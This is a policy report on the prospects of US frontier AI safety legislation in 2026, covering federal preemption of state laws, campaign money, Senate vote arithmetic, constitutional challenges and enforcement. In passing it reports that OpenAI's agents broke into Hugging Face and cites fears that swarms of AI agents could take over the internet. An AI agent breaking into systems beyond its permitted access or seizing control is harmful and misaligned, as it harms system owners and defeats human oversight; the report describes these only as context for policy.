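Opponents of preemption value the states' power for the same reason. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. He saw the states as a backstop when Congress stalls. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, welcomed serious regulation but called any attempt to tie the states' hands "not acceptable". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected to earlier federal moves.

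Alvarez also points out that the companies complain about a patchwork of state laws but have often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a single national standard. Safety groups therefore have some reason to fear that companies will lose interest in strengthening the federal rules once preemption is law.

Some Republicans in the states object as well. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, wrote a bill in 2026 that resembled California's SB 53 and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. A state House committee passed it unanimously. On 12 February, the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the June primary, with 69.5 percent of the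 vote. He also joined 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, in a letter against the June draft's three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

Fiefia's position still leaves room for a deal. At the December debate he said that three years was "a lifetime in AI", but that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wanted states to keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July version of the FRONTIER Act divides responsibility roughly this way. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also left room for a deal when he said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, is harder to satisfy, since she has denounced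 "any and all" efforts to preempt the states.

### The companies' call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought developers could greatly reduce the danger if they gained even a year or two before models reached critical abilities and used that time to work on alignment.

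His plan had three parts, as Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did.
- The US government might waive antitrust law so that companies could coordinate and set safety standards together.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American companies held back.

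Altman and Musk quickly agreed that the industry should slow down. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. A few days before the essay, researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

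All this made it harder for opponents in Congress to call safety rules an attack on the industry, but it did not commit the companies to supporting a particular bill. The September plan called for antitrust waivers and diplomacy from the government, and Amodei proposed legislation only in a second essay. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined the voluntary White House accord, which gave Trump an alternative to a statute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million that year to the main campaign group opposing strict AI regulation.

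### Campaign money and what it bought

Two rival networks of campaign groups together spent at least $117 million on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal rules in place of state ones. Public First supports stricter oversight and was founded by two former members of Congress, Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* identifies the main donors from federal records. The spending and results are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of the races involving Leading the Future were still undecided.

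| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, which gave about half of the money |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate, 85 percent against 59 percent, proves little because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also concentrated on the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's finding that by late October the networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. We therefore can't learn much from the November results about whether their money can change votes.

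The most direct contest between them was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost. Legislators elsewhere may well have taken his defeat as a warning, although the side that spent more lost. The victory also lost Leading the Future some of its funding. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman canceled a second gift of $25 million, and in October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

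In November, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Congress will now have members who have negotiated such bills with AI companies.

Candidates do not always vote the way their backers hope. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's biggest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI. Josh Gottheimer, whom the group endorsed in April, introduced the bill that would make the National Security Agency review models before release. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* criticizes the industry money behind the House Democrats' AI commission, but Gottheimer's membership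 complicates that criticism. Still, a lobby needs far fewer allies to block or weaken a bill than to pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman made much the same point after the election by reminding the other side that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Whether voters asked for this

Most Americans have supported AI rules in polls since well before the midterms. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Hendrix reported that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans held this view. The Republican figure matters more because the missing votes in Congress are Republican. By September 2026, 64 percent of Americans in an AP-NORC poll said AI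 was developing too fast.

It is much less clear that AI decided the election. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and Lau and colleagues cite its finding that more than half said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. But that question combined AI with data centers, and someone angry about a data center's effect on their electricity bill may have no opinion about capability thresholds. Shortly before the election, HR NEWS noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

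There were plenty of other reasons for Republicans to lose. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) described a campaign dominated by the cost of living and public corruption. Vance blamed the war with Iran, while Trump said Republicans had lost because he was not on the ballot, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026). Some Democrats made opposition to technology companies a large part of their campaigns. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) points to candidates in Texas and Ohio who used voters' unease about data centers. Those candidates won in a year when Democrats won in many unlikely places, so it is hard to know how much the issue helped them.

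A cautious member of Congress could reasonably conclude that voting for AI safety rules is politically safe. There is less evidence that voters would punish anyone for failing to pass a particular bill.

### The arithmetic from January 2027

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026) puts the Democrats at 260 House seats, with two Louisiana seats to be decided in runoffs on 12 December. Republicans have 173, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. The Senate will be 56 to 44, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports. If every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill, these are the numbers:

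| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

Each Louisiana seat that Democrats win would reduce the 30 by one. In the House, the party could lose 42 of its own members and still pass a bill without Republican votes, but in the Senate, leaders must find another Republican for every Democrat who refuses. A ceiling on state law could therefore attract several Republicans and still fail in the Senate, because it might drive away as many Democrats. House Democrats may also split. Boston 25 News' *Democrats are promising a big agenda. Their unity is already being tested* described the anger in September when two centrist Democrats saved a Republican procedural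 vote from failing.

Winning four Republican senators seems achievable. Hawley has already proposed mandatory federal testing, and Young supports a national standard, though his own bill relies on voluntary practices. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it would take a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans. Six House Republicans put their names to the main binding proposals of 2026: Obernolte, Houchin, Franklin, Maloy, Moran and Lawler. Even if all of them were in the new House, Democrats would need 24 more, and voting to override a president of one's own party is harder than sponsoring a bill.

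Just before the election, Trump told an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but added that at some point "we'll probably make deals". On 20 November he said he might work with them on health care. Two days later he wrote that it would be very hard to work with Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December.

Any bill that has not passed by 3 January dies and has to be reintroduced with a new number and go through committee again. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But Trahan has not finished her rewrite, so she will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress, though she can reuse the text and the agreements behind it.

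### Who would have to agree

The main participants are closer on safety duties than on state law.

| | Duties on developers | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump | Prefers that companies police themselves | Override those that impose "undue burdens" |
| Obernolte | Frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Override in the areas the federal law covers |
| Trahan | The same, with more on AI that builds AI | Keep any that are stricter |
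| Anthropic | Mandatory testing, with power to block a model | Override narrowly; resolve doubts in the states' favor |
| OpenAI | Mandatory testing, without power to block a model | Matching state laws that add up to a national standard |
| CCIA | Safety requirements that do not impose needless barriers | One consistent national approach |
| ARI and its allies | Binding rules in place of voluntary pledges | Keep any that are stricter |

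Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates, and could move quickly. He and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. A bill limited to disclosure, transparency and audits would probably pass the House easily in 2027, but it would be close to what three states already require and would not give the government the power to stop a dangerous model.

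Some advocates want to go much further than any of these bills would. Besides Sanders and his proposed ban, a new group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. They could make an auditing bill look moderate, or persuade some Democrats to hold out for something stronger.

The committees could also slow a bill. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. A single select committee on AI might avoid that, and Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, declined to rule one out in October. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs have since lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdiction. Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee, which his defeated challenger, Chris Van Hollen, had supported.

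The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists Cantwell as the expected chair of Senate Commerce. She led the fight against the moratorium, but her bill with Young would have CAISI develop only voluntary practices, so supporters of binding duties cannot assume she will help them. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead House Science, told FedScoop in *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* that AI was one of her priorities but that politics might make it trickier than quantum computing or fusion. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that more than 50 advocacy groups have asked party leaders to appoint as chairs only members who support binding rules, oppose the override of stronger state laws and refuse money from technology super PACs.

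Trump's signature is the hardest part to secure. Trahan's move to a federal floor should help her with unions, safety groups and her own party, but it also removes much of what Trump and the industry wanted from a federal law, and Obernolte has not agreed to it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats look for overlap with the March framework, such as protecting children and holding down electricity costs. They could pass those measures together with frontier safety duties, and perhaps offer a short, narrow override of state laws on catastrophic risk that would end unless Congress renewed it, though some safety groups would still object.

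Democrats could also attach the duties to a bill that Trump needs. A budget bill would avoid the 60-vote rule, but safety duties would probably run into the same Senate rules that Cruz struggled with, and Trump could veto it anyway. The annual defense bill is more promising. Johnson and Jeffries both support using this year's version to restrict chip exports to China, so leaders of both parties already accept it as a place for AI policy. Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block a safety provision in it. He vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

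## Whether the rules would survive preemption, lawsuits and repeal

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have survived a year of federal opposition. President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws in December 2025, but neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have sued over these three. Congress could still override them all with a single statute, and a First Amendment lawsuit could remove some of their disclosure duties. A state can also lose an AI law without a court striking it down, as Colorado did.

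### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Preemption takes two main forms:

- Express preemption: Congress states in a statute that states may not regulate something. When it deregulated the airlines, for example, it barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services.
- Conflict preemption: the statute may not mention state law at all, but a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

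Courts also sometimes conclude that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room.

Companies could almost always obey both a federal frontier law and the current state ones. If Congress allowed 72 hours for reporting an incident and California allowed 15 days, a company could satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. It is harder to predict whether a state law would be found to obstruct the federal one. If a federal official had the power to halt a dangerous model but decided against it, and a state then halted it, the developer could argue that the state was frustrating the federal system. Congress can prevent most of these disputes by stating which state laws survive, as a well-drafted federal floor would.

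An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. The president can tell federal lawyers to sue, and an agency can sometimes preempt state law with a rule, but only if Congress has given it that power. WilmerHale's *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) points out that Congress generally has to legislate on a subject before federal law can preempt state law, and that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The administration therefore has to persuade a judge that a state AI law violates some older statute or constitutional provision. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts this with the airline law, in which Congress chose to displace state law.

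### What Trump's order has produced

*Executive Order 14365*, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, assigned tasks to several parts of the government. Most of the results below come from Jung's June 2026 article for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF).

| What the order called for | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Began on 9 January; joined a lawsuit against Colorado in April |
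| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Not out by late June |
| A Commerce notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March | Not out by 30 September |
| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" | 11 March | Promised "very soon" in April; not out by late June |
| A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Still waiting for the list in late June |
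| A legislative proposal for Congress | None | Published on 20 March |

The order could reach the frontier laws. Commerce must list any law that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and that is the most obvious objection to SB 53. Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reports that an earlier draft criticized SB 53 specifically. The signed order, however, singles out only Colorado's law. Jung notes that the Justice Department relied on a private company, xAI, to bring the Colorado case and would find it harder to sue on its own. Lawsuits also have to challenge state laws one at a time.

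The funding threat gives the administration more leverage. It targets the same federal broadband grants as Senator Cruz's moratorium did, which come from the BEAD program Congress created in 2021. About $21 billion remains after the states' construction plans, and states hope to spend much of it on other uses, such as job training and telehealth. The order would deny this "non-deployment" money to any state with a law on the Commerce list. New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left over, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). The order also directs other departments to consider withholding discretionary grants unless states agree not to enforce their AI laws.

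The legal basis for the broadband condition looks weak. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but the Supreme Court requires them to be clear to the states in advance and related to the purpose of the program. The 2021 law did not make the money depend on a state's AI policy. The order tries to connect the two by having Commerce explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that an expert thought the attempt would probably fail if states sued.

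But a state will struggle to sue over money it has not yet been refused, so Commerce's delay has kept the threat in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) confirmed in September that the guidance identifying the excluded states was still to come. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the threat had influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills that session. Illinois still enacted the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months after the order. So far the order has deterred some new laws but has had no visible effect on the existing frontier laws.

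Congress is the greater danger to the state laws. A bill that only blocked them would need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold more than the 41 seats needed to stop it, so it is unlikely to pass before 2029 unless many Democrats change their minds. A bill that replaced the state laws with federal duties has a better chance of passing, and whether that would be a loss depends on what those duties are.

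### The First Amendment and forced disclosure

A law that makes a company publish a safety framework compels it to speak, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. The result depends heavily on which of three tests a judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set them out:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
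- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

The main test case so far concerns a milder California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) prints much of his decision. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather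 than *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning, though it had not shown that it was likely to. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, was still pending in July.

SB 53 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than AB 2013 because it requires developers to disclose judgments as well as facts. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit has since blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked one that made online businesses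 assess the risks their products posed to children, because the law required them "to opine on" those risks. Publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk looks similar. Courts have also rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, and scientists disagree about the danger of losing control of AI too.

California's best reply is that SB 53 mostly asks a company to describe what it already does. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. SB 53 also doesn't dictate a conclusion, so a developer that considers the risk negligible can say so. New York's new social media law is much more vulnerable on this point because it makes platforms display a warning whose message the state chose. The trade group NetChoice sued over it on 13 November,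 according to The Straits Times' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’* (2026).

Supporters of AB 2013 compare its summaries to ingredient labels and nutrition facts, as the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) explains. That comparison works fairly well for safeguards on a product people can buy, but badly for a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, since there is no customer to inform. The states ask for assessments of these internal models confidentially, which helps, but perhaps not enough, because the risk reports in the children's case also went to officials and the Ninth Circuit still treated them as compelled speech.

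The duty to publish a framework will therefore probably survive, while the duty to publish risk assessments is the one courts are most likely to strike down. The requirement to follow the framework is safer than either because it mainly regulates conduct. If a court struck down mandatory publication, a state could try requiring companies to file their frameworks with an agency and follow them, but outsiders could no longer compare them.

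Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts tied to products and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A law that requires a company to publish which tests it ran, what the model scored and which safeguards were running would be easier to defend than one that requires it to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It would also be better safety policy, because it would be more useful to anyone checking the company's work.

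A stronger law could even be safer on this ground. A rule requiring working bioweapons classifiers on every model above a threshold regulates what a company does, although a developer might argue that it interferes with the model's own expression. xAI argued something similar in Colorado, saying that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination would force it to change what its Grok chatbot said. A judge would probably be less receptive to this argument if the expression were instructions for making a pathogen.

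xAI also claims that AB 2013 takes its property by revealing trade secrets. This threatens the frontier laws much less. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, and calls this a safety valve. AB 2013 also covers models released as far back as 2022, before companies knew they would have to disclose anything about them.

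OpenAI and Anthropic posted their AB 2013 summaries without suing, but a single unwilling company could bring a case. A Ninth Circuit ruling against SB 53 would not bind the federal courts that hear challenges to the New York and Illinois laws, though judges there would certainly consider it. A federal statute imposing the same duties would face the same problem, because the First Amendment also limits Congress.

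### Whether one state may regulate a national industry

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long read this as limiting what states can do even when Congress has not acted, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this principle to AI. The legal memo is on the website of the American Innovators Network, an industry group.

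A challenger can make three arguments against a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause: that it discriminates against businesses from other states, that it controls conduct outside the state, or that its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits. Judges call the last of these *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 case. The discrimination argument fits the frontier laws poorly because they treat developers in San Francisco and Seattle alike. Critics rely on the other two. A developer generally builds one model for the whole country, so a rule in New York can affect how engineers work in California.

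The leading case makes both arguments difficult. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the farms were in other states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*, the producers argued for an "almost per se" rule against laws whose practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. The Court rejected that rule. It also found that the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate trade, though the justices disagreed about how the balancing should work. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major opponent of state AI laws, concedes in *the dormant commerce clause explained* that the force of the argument about out-of-state conduct is now debated.

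California can make Iowa farmers rebuild their barns, so it can probably make a company with over $500 million in revenue publish a framework. The Institute for Law & AI similarly predicted, in a commentary on a draft of Trump's order, that the most discussed state frontier laws would likely survive. The three state laws are also nearly identical, which keeps the burden down because a company can write one framework for all of them.

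State laws are probably most vulnerable where they cover models used only internally. The ban on pork applied to meat sold in California, whereas Illinois will require information about models that a company may use only in its California offices. A state order to stop training a model would be even more vulnerable, because it could deprive the whole country of a product. Some critics also want courts to adopt a different test. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes asking whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union, rather than merely burdening trade. For a challenge to succeed on that basis, judges would have to accept the doctrine and then decide that requiring a company to publish a safety plan undermines those conditions.

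Congress may authorize state rules that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. A federal floor that clearly authorized stricter state laws could therefore protect them from lawsuits under that clause as well as from preemption.

### What federal agencies can do after *Chevron*

A federal law would avoid the Commerce Clause objection, but any rules an agency wrote under it could face two others. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the deference that judges had given to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes for 40 years under *Chevron* (1984). And under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress.

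Suppose Congress told an agency to "promote the safe development of AI", and the agency used those words to ban the release of any model above a certain bioweapons threshold. Developers would argue that Congress never clearly gave the agency the power to keep products worth billions of dollars off the market, and they would probably win. If the statute itself banned such releases, developers could not make that argument and would have to show that the statute was unconstitutional or did not cover their model.

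The drawback of putting everything in the statute is that Congress is slow to revise it, as the aging threshold of 10^26 operations shows. *Loper Bright* allows a compromise in which Congress expressly gives an agency discretion over particular details, and judges check that the agency has stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. The safest design would put the duties to test and to add safeguards, along with the power to stop a model, in the statute, then name the numbers and methods that the agency may change. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does this well for emergency orders but less well for capability thresholds, because it never clearly lets the Under Secretary set them.

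The same doctrines also weaken the administration's effort to override state AI laws. To set a national disclosure standard for AI models, the FCC would have to broadly interpret statutes that Congress wrote for telephones and broadcasting. Without deference from judges, the agency would have trouble defending that interpretation, let alone using it to override SB 53. The FTC's planned policy statement is weaker still, because it would give the agency's view of the law without binding the states.

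### How Colorado lost its AI law before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the country's first comprehensive state AI law. It addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Companies that used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan or a home would have had to assess the risk of unfair treatment and take reasonable care to prevent it. These requirements were due to start on 1 February 2026, but in 2025 legislators could not agree on amendments and moved the date to 30 June 2026.

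xAI sued on 9 April 2026, two and a half months before the new date, and the Justice Department asked to join two weeks later. The department's own complaint argued that the law required and permitted discrimination by race and sex, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That argument has no obvious application to a frontier safety law. Colorado's attorney general then agreed with xAI to hold off enforcement, and on 27 April a magistrate judge approved the agreement. Jung counts this as the federal task force's first win, but no court had ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

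Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new law dropped requirements including the duty of reasonable care, risk-management programs, annual impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the attorney general. Companies' main duties are now to tell people when AI influences an important decision, let them correct personal data, and offer human review after a bad outcome where commercially reasonable. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader who had championed the 2024 law, as saying he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

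The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Colorado may not be able to enforce it then. The state adopted the detailed rules on 19 November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from adoption to ask for an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot begin enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked that companies have even longer, at least 12 months after the final rules come out. The Chamber considered the state's offer to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations" too vague to rely on.

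Colorado has not enforced any version of its law more than two and a half years after passing it. The delays mattered at least as much as the lawsuit. Each delay gave opponents another legislative session. Nobody had yet benefited from the law or spent years complying with it, so few people had a reason to defend it.

Among the frontier laws, the Illinois audits look most vulnerable to the same treatment. Illinois does not require companies to have a framework or an auditor until 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law, and legislators could change these requirements when they meet in the spring of 2027. New York replaced its ban on unreasonably risky releases before it took effect. California's law is less vulnerable because it took effect three months after signing, and companies have since built compliance programs around it.

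Colorado is still an imperfect comparison, because its law would have affected many employers, lenders and landlords, while the frontier laws affect a handful of developers, some of which support them. A legislature also has less to gain from repealing a law when the companies it covers have already written most of the required documents.

### Sunsets, budgets and empty offices

A sunset clause ends a law automatically unless legislators renew it. Broadband Breakfast reported that under the June draft of the federal bill, the transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, along with the freeze on state laws. The July version dropped the sunset clause.

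The argument for sunsets is that AI changes too quickly for anyone to write a lasting rule. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, favors starting with mandatory transparency because AI moves faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A sunset would force Congress to reconsider a threshold like 10^26 operations, which it might otherwise leave in place for decades. It can also make compromise easier, because neither side has to accept the other's terms permanently.

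But a sunset also makes a law much easier to end. Repealing a permanent federal law generally takes 60 votes in the Senate, whereas 41 senators can usually stop Congress from renewing one that is about to expire. Sometimes fewer are enough. In July 2023 the federal program for protecting dangerous chemical plants from terrorists expired after one senator blocked a quick vote on an extension that the House had approved 409 to 1.

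A law signed in mid-2027 with a three-year sunset would expire in mid-2030, perhaps just as companies and regulators were learning to use it. With a nine-year sunset, it would last until 2036, through two presidential elections, but by then its technical details would probably be useless unless an agency could update them.

If the safety duties expired while the ban on state laws continued, the country could be left with no rules. Ending both together is fairer and gives each side a reason to renew, since companies would lose their protection from state laws when the public lost the federal safeguards. But if renewal talks failed, states might need a year or more to pass new laws. It would be better to let only the ban on state laws expire, keep the federal duties permanent, and require the agency to review their technical details every year. Companies would like this less, so the bill might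 lose votes.

A permanent law can also fail because the state has too few staff to run it. New York has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to carry out the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. As companies prepared to register in November, the state named the new office's first employee, Mark Gilman, a former general counsel at a compliance technology company, but it has not said how large the staff will eventually be. That is a late start for a law that takes effect in January, though the office will at first mostly register companies and receive reports, which requires less expertise than judging safeguards.

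The FRONTIER Act would depend far more on its agency. Without an Under Secretary, nobody could issue the minimum requirements for frameworks or license the independent assessors that the largest developers must hire. An administration that disliked the law could weaken it without seeking repeal, by leaving the post empty or asking Congress for very little money. Even a willing administration can be late. The Commerce Department, which would run the FRONTIER Act, missed the 90-day deadline for its list of state laws by more than three months, even though the president wanted the list.

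Congress could limit the damage by writing default rules that apply when the agency misses a deadline. For example, the statute could contain a basic list of required tests and safeguards that takes effect after 180 days unless the Under Secretary has issued a better one. It could also let a developer use any assessor that meets stated conditions until the licensing system is ready. Companies would then have duties from a known date, and an administration would have to act to change them.

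## Catching and punishing violations

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and no court appears to have found a developer in breach of it. California's biggest case against an AI company, its suit over the break-in by OpenAI's agents, is based on two much older laws. SB 53 does require developers to follow their frameworks, but the state has to find out about a breach and then prove what the framework required. Even then, the fine may be too small to matter to the company.

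### One breach, from start to finish

Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer, finally has working bioweapons classifiers. Its published framework promises to run them on every conversation. In March it quietly switches them off for 200 business customers who complained that they slowed the model down. Even if nobody gets hurt, Northgate has broken California's law because it is not following its own framework.

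A developer that switches off a classifier probably doesn't have to tell anyone, because the state definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require an injury or a catastrophe. The attorney general would have to find out some other way.

An employee might report the violation. When California's legislature was about to pass SB 53, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* predicted that catching a company would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers, because legislators had just cut outside audits from the bill. SB 53 would protect a member of Northgate's safety team who reported the change, but it might not protect the salesperson who arranged it.

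From 2028, an Illinois auditor would have a good chance of finding the breach, since a log of which customers have classifiers is easy to check. But the audit is annual, so the state might not learn about a change made in March until the following year. A researcher or journalist with a business account could find it sooner by asking the model a question it should refuse, though this only works for models people can buy.

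If the attorney general suspects a violation, the office can subpoena documents before it sues. It needs people who can understand them, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In court, the state would have to show that Northgate was large enough to need a framework, that the published version contained the promise on the day in question, and that Northgate broke that promise. The usual civil standard applies, so the state only needs to show that each point is more likely than not, and Northgate's own logs would probably decide the case.

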